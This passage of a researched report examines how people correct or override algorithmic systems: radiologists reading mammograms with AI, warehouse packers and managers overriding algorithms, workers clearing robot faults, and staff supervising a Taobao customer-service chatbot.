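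Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check whether those women developed cancer over the following two to three years. A radiologist who rejected an alert may have spared a healthy woman a recall or missed a second chance to find a cancer.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6%, with a similar recall rate. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's because radiologists chose which software to use for each scan. Some read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, for practical reasons such as the AI viewer lacking a zoom function at first and consensus conferences running more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. This left the control group with more of the suspicious scans,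 and so more of the cancers. Before adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues tested their correction in several ways and got similar answers, so the benefit is probably real, though its size depends on the adjustment.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Trials of whole programmes can't easily show what happens when the software is wrong, because such cases are rare, but experimenters can create as many as they like. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly benign to highly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

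| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares ratings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated those mammograms with no suggestion.

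Another experiment seemed to find the opposite problem, that radiologists gave an algorithm too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without the predictions of an algorithm published in 2019. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, while the clinical history did.

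Giving the predictions too little weight can't by itself explain the result, because radiologists who underweight good advice should still gain a little from it. Agarwal and colleagues identified a second mistake. Radiologists treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a shadow misleads the radiologist and the algorithm in the same way, the radiologist counts one piece of evidence twice and becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The predictions helped when the algorithm was confident or the radiologist unsure, and did harm when the algorithm was unsure or the radiologist confident. The study counted an answer as wrong if it disagreed with a panel of five senior radiologists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test.

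The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. Anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse when it is wrong, even if they give it less weight than it deserves. A drop in accuracy on wrongly advised cases therefore shows that the advice influenced people's decisions. Showing that it influenced them too much would require comparing the losses from wrong advice with the gains from good advice, in a realistic mix of cases.

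In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with it. For cancers that the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many of these cancers, which made up 14 of the 40 in the set.

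The readers moved their gaze slightly less often on the unmarked cancers, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. A difference that small seems unlikely to account for a loss of 32 percentage points, although Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), says the eye-tracking data explain the mechanism. The readers may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

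Surprisingly, when the software wrongly marked a healthy area, readers cleared the woman more often than they had without AI, 39% of the time instead of 21%. One example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) suggests why. The software marked three areas on a normal mammogram but scored them only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall the woman without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores probably reassured them despite the marks.

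*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a study with fewer software errors, presents the same change in attention as an advantage. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they were more accurate and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Reading time barely changed, at about 30 seconds either way (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Looking less at the rest of the breast is efficient if the software has marked the right places, but it could also lead a reader to miss a cancer that the software missed.

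Heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the software may help radiologists resist incorrect advice. In a study by Pesapane's team in Milan, six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and then with both advice and heatmaps. The team had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), readers who saw an altered recommendation before deciding followed it 36% of the time without heatmaps and 18% of the time with them. But the heatmaps always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, a far higher share than in normal screening.

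A radiologist can also recognise an error and fail to act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates. In 19% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed their recommendation for the patient to match the wrong estimate. In the five-step version of the error-correction model, these trainees completed the noticing step but failed at the deciding step.

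The opposite mistake also occurs in real screening. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, software acted as a third reader that could send a case to the consensus discussion on its own. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussion led to a recall for 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% in the software group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the radiologist group. Stricter recall decisions would be expected to raise that percentage, but cancer was also found about twice as often in the software group when all flagged women were counted, recalled or not. The radiologists seem to have demanded more evidence from the software than from a colleague.

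### Whether a person has to read every scan

If radiologists make poor use of AI advice, one answer is to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be best to handle most cases this way and give few to a radiologist with AI advice. They found that many more cases would be best read by a radiologist with AI advice if radiologists learned to use the predictions properly.

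Neither MASAI nor PRAIM allowed software to clear a scan alone. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this by assuming that no radiologist had read the scans tagged "normal". Reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, almost the same gain as when radiologists read those scans.

In the real study, radiologists found 20 cancers among the AI group's 154,891 "normal" scans and recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer. Reading those scans once, at the average of 39 seconds each, takes nearly 1,700 hours. The error formula counts every mistake equally, so by that measure the reading is a large net loss. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, but the reading is worthwhile only if finding one cancer justifies about 94 unnecessary recalls and more than 80 hours of a radiologist's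 time.

Some radiologists are prepared to rely on low scores. In a study of past mammograms described in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded that radiologists can probably trust low-risk results in a programme that screens every year. The yearly interval matters because most women in the Swedish programme wait 18 months or two years before another screening could find a missed cancer.

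Lång and colleagues also argue that leaving the final decision to radiologists is a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, whereas the legal position of software that reads alone is uncertain. That may be a good reason for a hospital to keep a radiologist involved in every scan, but it is separate from expecting the radiologist to catch what the software missed.

### Strain, blame and the patient

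For reading scans, the evidence supports Wang and colleagues' view that AI failures in medical imaging are mainly cognitive. A radiologist who overrules the AI's score has to be right but doesn't have to reassure anyone in the process.

Reading can still be stressful. Lång and colleagues worried that radiologists would feel anxious about reading alone and would refer more cases to consensus meetings, but the referral rate was similar with AI (3.8%) and without it (3.7%). Consensus meetings remained available, though, so no radiologist had to make a difficult decision alone.

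Fear of liability could also distort radiologists' decisions. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the woman turns out to have cancer, the records may show that the software marked the tumour and a doctor overruled it. Recalling her would have been safer for the doctor. If this fear dominated, radiologists would probably accept nearly every flag, but MASAI's readers cleared 61% of the women with the highest-risk flag, and PRAIM's rejected 52% of the alerts they saw. These figures are indirect evidence from two countries, and radiologists might behave differently where patients sue more readily. The figures are also a poor measure of how the radiologists felt, because a radiologist can clear a woman and worry about it for months.

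We learn even less about burnout from the trials. MASAI's planned outcomes covered cancers, recalls, workload and cost, and PRAIM's covered cancers, recalls, the software's predictions and reading time. Fewer readings should help tired staff if employers don't fill the time with more scans, but Eisemann and colleagues expect demand to rise as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. Removing the easy scans would also make the remaining work more intense. Median reading time was 16 seconds for a scan tagged "normal", 30 seconds for one without a tag and 99 seconds for one with a safety-net alert.

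None of this strain is emotional labour, because radiologists have nobody to display a feeling to while reading mammograms. An anxious radiologist can look again, compare earlier images or ask a colleague, and each of these may reduce the anxiety by improving the decision. By contrast, rechecking an answer does little to help a worker facing an angry customer.

Radiologists meet patients in other parts of the job. In the MASAI trial, the unit in Malmö that read the scans also examined the women it recalled, and Hernström and colleagues write that spending less time on reading would free breast radiologists for "more complex patient-centred tasks". A recalled woman may be frightened even if she turns out to be healthy, and whoever gives her the result has to respond to that fear. AI could therefore shift a radiologist's job from cognitive work towards emotional work.

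AI also gives patients something new to ask about. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* (2026) describes a randomised survey using hypothetical reports, in which trust was lower when the AI and the radiologist disagreed than when they agreed. The article recommends explaining the AI's role and limits to avoid needless anxiety. Pesapane wants trainees to practise for the patient who asks whether a computer read her mammogram, because a "yes" needs a proper explanation.

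## Overriding packing instructions and clearing robot faults in warehouses

At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm selects which items to pack, in what order and in which box, to waste as little box space as possible. But the packer has the goods in hand and can use a different box. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages.

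Sun and colleagues found that packers' departures from their instructions, taken together, increased packing time and made the warehouses less efficient. This is surprising because the error-correction model ought to suit packing even better than it suits mammography. A packer usually knows within seconds whether the goods fit, while a radiologist may wait two years to learn whether a decision was right.

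### Why packers change the box

Sun and colleagues propose two mechanisms, one of which is information deviation, where a worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, Alibaba's algorithm didn't account for whether goods would fold or compress, so packers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it prescribed, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) explain in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*.

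In a complexity deviation, the instruction works in theory, but the worker can't follow it exactly or doesn't want to. Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* gives the example of an order with many items or unusual shapes. The items may fit the prescribed box in only one arrangement, and a packer who doesn't find it uses a larger box. Sun and colleagues suspected that packers switched boxes to save effort, even though switching took longer and cost more money. The extra time can come from struggling with the smaller box before switching.

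The size of the new box is only a rough guide to why a worker overrode the instruction. The online supermarket Picnic plans its packing by volume and fills no tote beyond 85%, to leave some slack. Even so, Goslinga (2022), in *A Two-Stage 3D Bin Packing Algorithm*, reports that workers sometimes receive instructions they cannot carry out, because an article's volume fits the space but its dimensions do not. A worker who uses more space then is correcting an error in the instruction. Goslinga's solution was software that uses each article's width, height and length.

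### Redesigning the algorithm around overrides

Sun and colleagues changed the packing instructions rather than trying to make packers more obedient. They used machine learning to predict which orders packers would move to a larger box, and their new algorithm prescribed a larger box for those orders from the start. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, these "targeted packages" were the ones with a predicted chance of more than 50% that the packer would overrule the instruction.

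The researchers then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one. According to the Kellogg School of Management's summary, the study covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in August and September 2018. Because the researchers randomised orders rather than workers, the result does not depend on whether one group happened to have faster or more compliant packers.

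Packers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of targeted packages under the original algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Average packing time for targeted packages fell by 4.5%.

In Kellogg's summary, workers' "deviation probability" fell from 30.1% to 24.5%. The paper's abstract in *Management Science* instead gives a fall from 29.5% to 23.8%, counting switches to larger boxes on targeted packages. The Kellogg figures are slightly higher probably because they count every kind of deviation, including switches to smaller boxes, but the summary does not define the term. Both pairs are far above 5.8% because that figure covers all packages, most of which gave packers no trouble.

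The predictions were useful but not very accurate. Under the original algorithm, packers switched to a larger box for only 29.5% of the targeted packages, so about 70% would not have needed one. If the software expected packers to overrule the instruction more than half the time for these packages, it overestimated the problem. Olin Blog reports that the new algorithm may increase material costs but that faster packing saves more, with an estimated net benefit to Alibaba of over $2.6 million a year.

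The time saving also seems too large to come only from fewer switches. For every 1,000 targeted packages, packers made 57 fewer switches and saved the time it takes to pack 45 orders. If avoided switches explained the whole saving, each switch would have taken about four-fifths of the time needed to pack an order. That is possible if the packer more or less starts again, but a roomier box probably also helped packers who would have stuck with the smaller one.

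### When a correct instruction is a bad one

Whether an override corrects an error depends on what counts as the right box. If it is the smallest box that can hold the goods, a packer who folds a coat to fit a smaller box corrects an error, and one who takes a larger box introduces one. If it is the box that costs least once the packer's time is included, some of the switches to larger boxes were also corrections, though the packer had already lost time on the original instruction.

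The system's error rate depends partly on who carries out its instructions. The original algorithm might work well for a robot that could find the one workable arrangement every time. For human packers, Sun and colleagues treated a predictable override as evidence of a fault in the instruction, and changed the instruction. The error-correction model omits this use of overrides. Besides fixing individual packages, overrides can be recorded and used to identify instructions that people have trouble following. The record doesn't explain why they have trouble, but the new algorithm only needed to predict when they would.

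Grand-Clément and Pauphilet generalise the idea. They describe what actually happens as a mixture of the algorithm's recommendations and the person's usual practice:

*actual policy* = *θ* × *recommended policy* + (1 − *θ*) × *usual policy*

At an adherence level of *θ* = 0.9, a person follows the algorithm nine times in ten and otherwise does what they did before. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that even rare departures can make the result much worse than either following the algorithm completely or ignoring it. This can happen when decisions build on one another, because a recommended step may help only if the person also takes the next one. A designer who knows that people will follow only part of a plan may therefore get better results by recommending a less ambitious one.

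Overrides can also reduce performance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8% overall. But their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little history to learn from, and lowered it for products in decline.

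### Enforcing the instruction instead

Amazon appears to be choosing the opposite remedy for a different kind of override. Its Full Facility Load Balancing tool checks staffing about every three minutes and identifies workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon says the figures are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models, and that managers stay in charge.

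Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly overrode, disabled or dodged the company's automated staffing software, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). They complained that the software missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. According to the same report, Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change managers' behaviour and made "hard enforcement" its goal for 2026.

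Whether enforcement makes sense depends on why managers override. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* says that they resisted particularly when a recommendation seemed likely to hurt their own area's productivity by leaving it short of people. These managers may be protecting one area at the expense of the whole building, but they may also know that a quiet area is about to become busy. Amazon could find out which matters more by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results, much as Sun and colleagues did with orders. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

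BGR reports that constant overriding seemed to hinder Amazon's efforts to improve the system. This makes sense, because nobody can learn what a recommendation would have achieved if managers never carry it out.

General distrust of algorithms is probably not the main reason workers override packing instructions. In another Alibaba experiment, which Olin Blog describes, 50 pickers spent 15 days collecting goods from shelves. Half received their tasks from a machine and half from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm. Workers thought the machine's assignments were fairer, and those who received them worked 17% to 19% more efficiently. This small study covered only a simple task, but it suggests that workers can welcome an algorithm that assigns their tasks and still reject one that chooses their boxes.

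### Clearing faults on the warehouse floor

A packer who changes a box acts before the parcel leaves, but people who look after warehouse robots often act only after a machine has stopped or dropped something. Much of their work is manual.

SupplyChainBrain's *He's One of the Only Humans at Work — and He Loves It* (2018) describes an early example in Shanghai, where four people looked after hundreds of robots that packed about 200,000 boxes a day. One of them, a 25-year-old engineer called Zou Rui, stood for much of an eight-hour shift watching a mechanical arm pick up parcels with a suction cup. Zou rushed to fix anything that looked odd and spent the rest of the time making notes about the arm's performance in a binder. Bainbridge had warned that keeping a log does not keep an operator attentive, though a moving arm gives the operator more to watch than a steady dial does.

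Amazon's stowing robot places goods on fabric shelving units called pods, whose bins have elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 100,000 stowing attempts at a large warehouse, including what went wrong.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% | None |
| Item not inserted but still in the gripper | 9.31% | The machine returns it to a buffer and can try again |
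| Item fell to the floor | 3.77% | Somebody has to retrieve it |
| Other defect, such as an item hanging out of its bin | 0.82% | It may cause trouble when the pod moves |
| Item damaged | 0.24% | Amazon bears a high cost |

Most failures did not need a person, because the robot sensed that there was too little room and kept hold of the item. Most items were dropped when the robot did not sense the problem and carried on. Hudson and colleagues also mention jams, subsystems that need restarting and robots that need moving by hand, but do not count these in their outcome categories. A robot could therefore rarely drop items but stop often, or the reverse.

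Before an item reaches the robot, a worker checks it for damage, an expired date or an open box, and sets aside goods the robot cannot handle, such as liquids. This worker is in the loop and feeds three robotic workcells. Human observers did after-the-fact review by labelling all 100,000 outcomes.

The robot's settings affect how much clearing up people have to do. On 4.8% of stows, the robot failed to move the elastic bands fully aside. It went ahead anyway, because 60% of those attempts still succeeded and each took only another one to four seconds. But this problem caused 19% of the dropped items. By those figures, the robot stowed about four items in this way for each one it dropped.

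That may help the robot's hourly rate, but the rate does not include the time someone spends picking up the fifth item. Alibaba's original algorithm similarly accounted for box space but not the packer's effort. Hudson and colleagues write that the behaviour needs to change as Amazon expands the system, and that they are developing software to decide when the robot should abort.

### Quick fixes and repairs

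A worker who finds a stopped robot can restart it or find out why it stopped. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026), a study of the people who keep deployed robots running, calls the first intervention and the second troubleshooting. Its example comes from a university help desk, where a rare bug froze a small humanoid robot's conversation while its arms kept moving. A helper found the robot with its joints overheating, let them cool, rebooted it and put it back to work without fixing the bug. Taking it out of service for a proper repair seemed worse than dealing with an occasional freeze.

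Warehouse operators face the same choice with much more at stake. A floor worker can clear a jam in a minute, while a technician who looks for the cause may have to keep a workcell idle for much longer. The quick fix is often sensible. But if nobody records it, the company may keep losing money to the same fault, as Alibaba would have if it had treated each packer's choice of a larger box as a one-off decision. A useful fault log would therefore record what people had to do as well as whether the robot restarted.

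### Help from a distance

Operators can give robots some kinds of help remotely. If a robot arm's software cannot find a good place to grip an item, an operator can mark one on the camera image, and the arm can then pick up the item.

Other robots pass the whole task to someone on site. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Amazon's picking robot, which has a sense of touch, calls on workers to take over items it can't handle. A remote operator would be little help with an item that had fallen behind a machine. Remote assistance can reduce trips across the warehouse floor, but someone still has to be nearby to make the remaining ones.

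Pavement delivery robots show how easily people overlook this labour. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found that human operators quietly followed robots along their whole routes, although the robots appeared to travel unassisted. Restaurant staff also loaded the food, divided orders too big for one robot and called for backup units. They noticed that human riders, unlike the robots, could balance a bulky order on their laps.

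### How many robots one person can look after

Fan-out is the number of similar robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003). The formula is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot.

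The formula can be applied to the stowing robots, which averaged 224 items an hour in March 2025. At an 86% success rate, that means about 261 attempts an hour, of which about 10 would end with something on the floor, or one every six minutes. If retrieving an item takes one minute and the robot should wait until someone has done it, the fan-out is (6 + 1)/1, or seven robots. If each retrieval took two minutes, it would be four.

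Both the one-minute retrieval time and the need to act at once are assumptions. One person could look after more robots if items can lie on the floor until a convenient moment, but jams would reduce that number.

The formula gives the number of robots that keeps one person constantly busy, since each of the seven robots needs one minute of attention in every seven. If engineers halved the rate of dropped items, neglect time would rise to 12 minutes and fan-out to 13. A person looking after 13 robots would still make 60 retrievals an hour and would have further to walk. More reliable robots therefore make the job easier only if the employer assigns each person fewer of them than the formula allows.

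Robot faults occur at uneven intervals. When two robots stop at the same time, one has to wait, and the longer the first repair takes, the more likely a third will stop. An employer who wants robots back at work quickly has to assign each person fewer robots than the theoretical limit and accept that people will sometimes have nothing to do.

Experiments have found that one person can handle only a modest number of robots when each needs individual attention. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of remote search-and-rescue robots, calculated a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. Fan-out is one divided by the share of the person's time that each robot takes, so a planning robot took about 43% of that time and a non-planning robot about 60%. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites earlier simulations of a search task by Olsen and Wood,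 in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person. Olsen and Wood expected this number to vary widely between tasks.

One person can control many more robots by commanding them as a group. In a military exercise in 2021, Taranta and colleagues had one user control 174 air and ground vehicles through high-level commands. But a single command can't clear jams across a group of robots. When each fault needs its own visit, the work grows at least in proportion to the number of faults.

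High rates of autonomy can also make staffing needs look lower than they are. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that remote staff watch about 20 pavement robots each, sometimes more. If the remaining 0.8% of the route took 0.8% of the time, the formula would allow 125 robots per person. But a robot with a stuck wheel can take up several minutes of a person's time without covering any distance. The article is a short news report on robots outside warehouses, so its figures are only a rough comparison.

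### Staffing, injuries and pay

Companies publish much more about what their robots achieve than about how often people intervene to help them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that Amazon reports operating more than a million robots. The robot maker Figure AI reports that its robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* finds that manufacturers of such robots do not disclose intervention counts. Without the number and length of interventions, an outsider can't calculate fan-out or tell whether a robot has saved labour or shifted it to someone else.

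The average number of workers per Amazon warehouse was the lowest in 16 years, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited by Fortune (2025), although Amazon's expansion of smaller sites explains at least part of the fall. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Mulls Plan to Automate 600K Warehouse Jobs* reports on internal documents, seen by The New York Times, that set a goal of automating 75% of fulfilment operations. The plans reportedly involved avoiding future hiring, which Fortune distinguishes from dismissing current workers. Neither the headcount nor the plan shows how many of the remaining workers spend their time on robot faults.

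If a company cuts too many staff, it may lose people its robots depend on. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) simulated delivery robots that called on human transporters when they needed assistance. Lateness was lower when human transporters worked without robots. With the roster cut to 44 transporters, the gap more than doubled, because the robots' requests took time from the same scarce staff. Warehouses have different distances and tasks, and dedicated fault clearers might avoid the problem, but an employer would have to include their wages in the cost of the robots.

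Hudson and colleagues, who work for Amazon, expect fewer injuries if robots fill only the top rows of pods, because people would no longer need step ladders to stow goods there. The company estimates that people would also work 4.5% faster. The expected drop in injuries is a prediction based on the layout of the work and does not establish that injuries have fallen. People would still stow goods in the lower rows, where Hudson and colleagues say crouching slows them down.

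There seem to be no public injury or pay figures that separate people who clear robot faults from other warehouse workers. A site-wide average would mix them with pickers and packers. It would also hide differences among the overseers, since an engineer who repairs a robot arm, a floor worker who retrieves fallen goods and a remote operator who marks where a robot should grip an item probably earn different wages and face different risks.

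### Physical effort and strain without a customer

Correcting is usually the easiest of the five steps in the error-correction model for someone who works at a screen. For someone who clears robot faults, noticing may take no effort, because the machine has stopped, but correcting means walking to it, making sure it can't move, reaching in and lifting something out. The worker still has to judge what has gone wrong and whether it is safe to restart, but even someone who makes every decision correctly can end the shift with a sore back. Job evaluation would score that burden as a physical demand.

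Remote operators do no lifting, and their work is closer to a radiologist's because they view a stream of images and make a decision about each. If a company moves these decisions to remote staff, workers on site may be left with the walking and carrying and have less chance to learn how the robots work.

Workers who override packing instructions or clear robot faults do not have to calm customers, so their work is not emotional labour in Hochschild's sense. Showing frustration does not make a robot fault worse.

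The work can still be upsetting. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) used online communities and interviews with 16 Amazon fulfilment centre workers to study the algorithms that direct and measure them. It found that these systems tended to reduce workers and their labour to numbers, and described ways workers resisted. The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and they covered warehouse work in general. But someone who clears faults under similar measurement might have good reason to worry about a stoppage they didn't cause.

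Loss of control can add to the strain. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* argues that central planning systems erode order pickers' sense of autonomy. The freedom to choose another box may therefore have some value to packers even when it saves no time. Sun and colleagues' redesign left packers that freedom but gave them less reason to use it. The kind of enforcement Amazon reportedly plans would take some freedom of choice away from managers.

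A stopped line can also make colleagues and supervisors impatient, and a technician may have to hide irritation from them. This is an emotional demand, but calming them is incidental to the repair, and they have little reason to stay impatient once the machine runs again. If a dropped item delays a parcel, customer service staff deal with the customer's anger, and the person who picked the item up may never hear about it.

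## Supervising a customer service chatbot: the Taobao experiment

Wang and colleagues ran their randomised experiment on Taobao's supervised chatbot in August 2024. The results show how well the error-correction model works when the person affected by an error is waiting for a reply.

### How Alibaba divided the chats

About 38,000 gig workers staff Taobao's online customer service, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of an earlier AI assistant for these workers, reports about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats alone.

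The experiment covered 647 workers, who had been in the job for about a year on average. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised the chatbot, while the other 345, the control group, handled every chat themselves. Software labelled each incoming chat as AI-eligible or AI-ineligible. The chatbot answered the supervising group's eligible chats, and the workers answered the rest. The control group's chats were labelled the same way, so the researchers could compare eligible chats with and without the chatbot.

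The data contain 680,676 chats, which appear to include those from the two-week baseline period before the experiment. Only 39,432 (5.8%) were AI-eligible. More than half of the chats the chatbot answered were about payments, whereas the largest category across the platform was after-sales problems.

The chatbot inferred the customer's problem from order records and earlier chats, asked questions to narrow it down, then followed a standard procedure for that type of problem. Two algorithms monitored the conversation, one for signs of frustration or other negative emotions in the customer's wording and the other for requests beyond what the chatbot was meant to handle. Either could transfer the chat to the worker, who could also watch it on a special screen and step in sooner.

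Workers had about three chats open at a time. An average chat lasted 462 seconds, and the worker spent 213 of them looking at something else. So it isn't surprising that the algorithms triggered 82% of the transfers and workers only 18%.

Wang and colleagues describe a successful takeover. A customer had paid 653 for an order and received a refund of 598. The chatbot apologised, checked the order and replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. The worker who took over asked for the order number, found a service fee that the refund had left out, and paid back the difference. A person corrected the chatbot's wrong answer, much as the model would predict.

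### Faster chats and lower ratings

The researchers compared how each group's results changed when the experiment began. They measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and how the customer rated the service from 1 to 5.

AI-eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.412 points compared with the control group's. The supervising workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2% and ratings did not clearly change.

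The small gain could offset the large loss because it applied to many more chats. A fall of 0.412 on 5.8% of chats lowers the overall average by about 0.02 points, while a rise of 0.091 on the other 94.2% adds about 0.09. The measured overall rise was 0.055, close to the difference between the two, but the estimate was too uncertain to count as an improvement.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had little effect on whether customers' problems were solved, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that ratings fell. Repeat contacts about AI-eligible chats rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. When the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the estimate was 2.5 points and statistically significant. An increase of that size would be modest, since about 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact, but the data don't rule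 it out.

Customers rated only 17% of chats. The share was similar in the two groups, which makes the comparison fair, but customers who leave ratings may think differently from those who don't.

### Four outcomes of a supervised chat

To find out when human intervention worked, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 supervised chats by whether and how a worker took over. In a technical escalation, an algorithm transferred the chat because the request was beyond the chatbot. In an emotional escalation, an algorithm transferred the chat because it detected frustration or doubts about the service. In a human-initiated escalation, the worker stepped in before either algorithm did. In the remaining chats, nobody took over. The researchers paired each chat with a similar one that a control worker had handled from start to finish.

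| What happened | Share of supervised chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Human-initiated escalation | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points | −0.858 |

The percentage changes in duration given here differ from those in the paper, which reports increases of 19.1%, 40.8% and 9.5% and a fall of 64.6%. The researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A coefficient of −0.646 multiplies the duration by *e*^−0.646, or about 0.52, so the chats were 48% shorter. The same correction changes the overall reduction for AI-eligible chats from 16.8% to 15.5%.

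Technical escalations support the error-correction model. When the chatbot could not resolve a problem, a person supplied what was missing, and the customer was about as satisfied as if a person had answered from the start. The exchange took longer, probably because the worker had to read the conversation and sometimes repeat parts of it.

Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. The customers were also more likely to come back with the same problem, so workers had failed to solve the problem as well as to soothe hurt feelings. The labels record which algorithm reacted first, not what had gone wrong. If a request was too hard for the chatbot and the second algorithm didn't notice, the customer might keep getting unhelpful answers until the first algorithm detected the frustration. The paper would then count a technical failure as an emotional escalation.

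### Where the lower ratings came from

The university's article on the study emphasises failed rescues. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that a rescue "may not be effective at all" when customers feel strongly negative. For an individual chat, an emotional escalation did have the worst result. Its contribution to the overall fall in ratings also depends on how often it happened, so each effect has to be multiplied by its share of chats:

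(0.441 × −0.007) + (0.086 × −0.928) + (0.123 × −0.524) + (0.350 × −0.858) ≈ −0.45

The total is close to the 0.412-point fall the researchers found by a different method. About 0.30 of the 0.45 points, or two thirds, came from chats that no person took over. Emotional escalations contributed about 0.08 points, so ratings would still have fallen by about 0.37 if workers had made all the customers in those chats as happy as customers in the control group.

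Frustrated customers were more likely to leave a rating, so an alternative is to weight each outcome by the number of rated chats. The total is again about −0.45, and chats without a takeover account for 62% of it. Failed rescues are not the main cause of the lower ratings under either calculation.

Customers seem to have marked down chats in which the chatbot solved their problem. They were no more likely to come back than customers served by a person, and their chats took about half as long. Wang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's style of communication led to the lower ratings. Customers may also have disliked dealing with a machine, however well it wrote. Davison (2026) reports in *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* that 50% of the 3,566 customers in a Gartner survey said generative AI made customer service easier, but 87% considered it essential to be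 able to reach a person.

Technical escalations complicate both explanations, because those customers also started with the chatbot. The chatbot handled about a third of each conversation on average, yet ratings did not fall. Perhaps customers mostly rate whoever they spoke to last. Alibaba could test this by having workers close a random sample of chats that the chatbot had successfully finished. If ratings recovered, a short human ending might be worth its cost.

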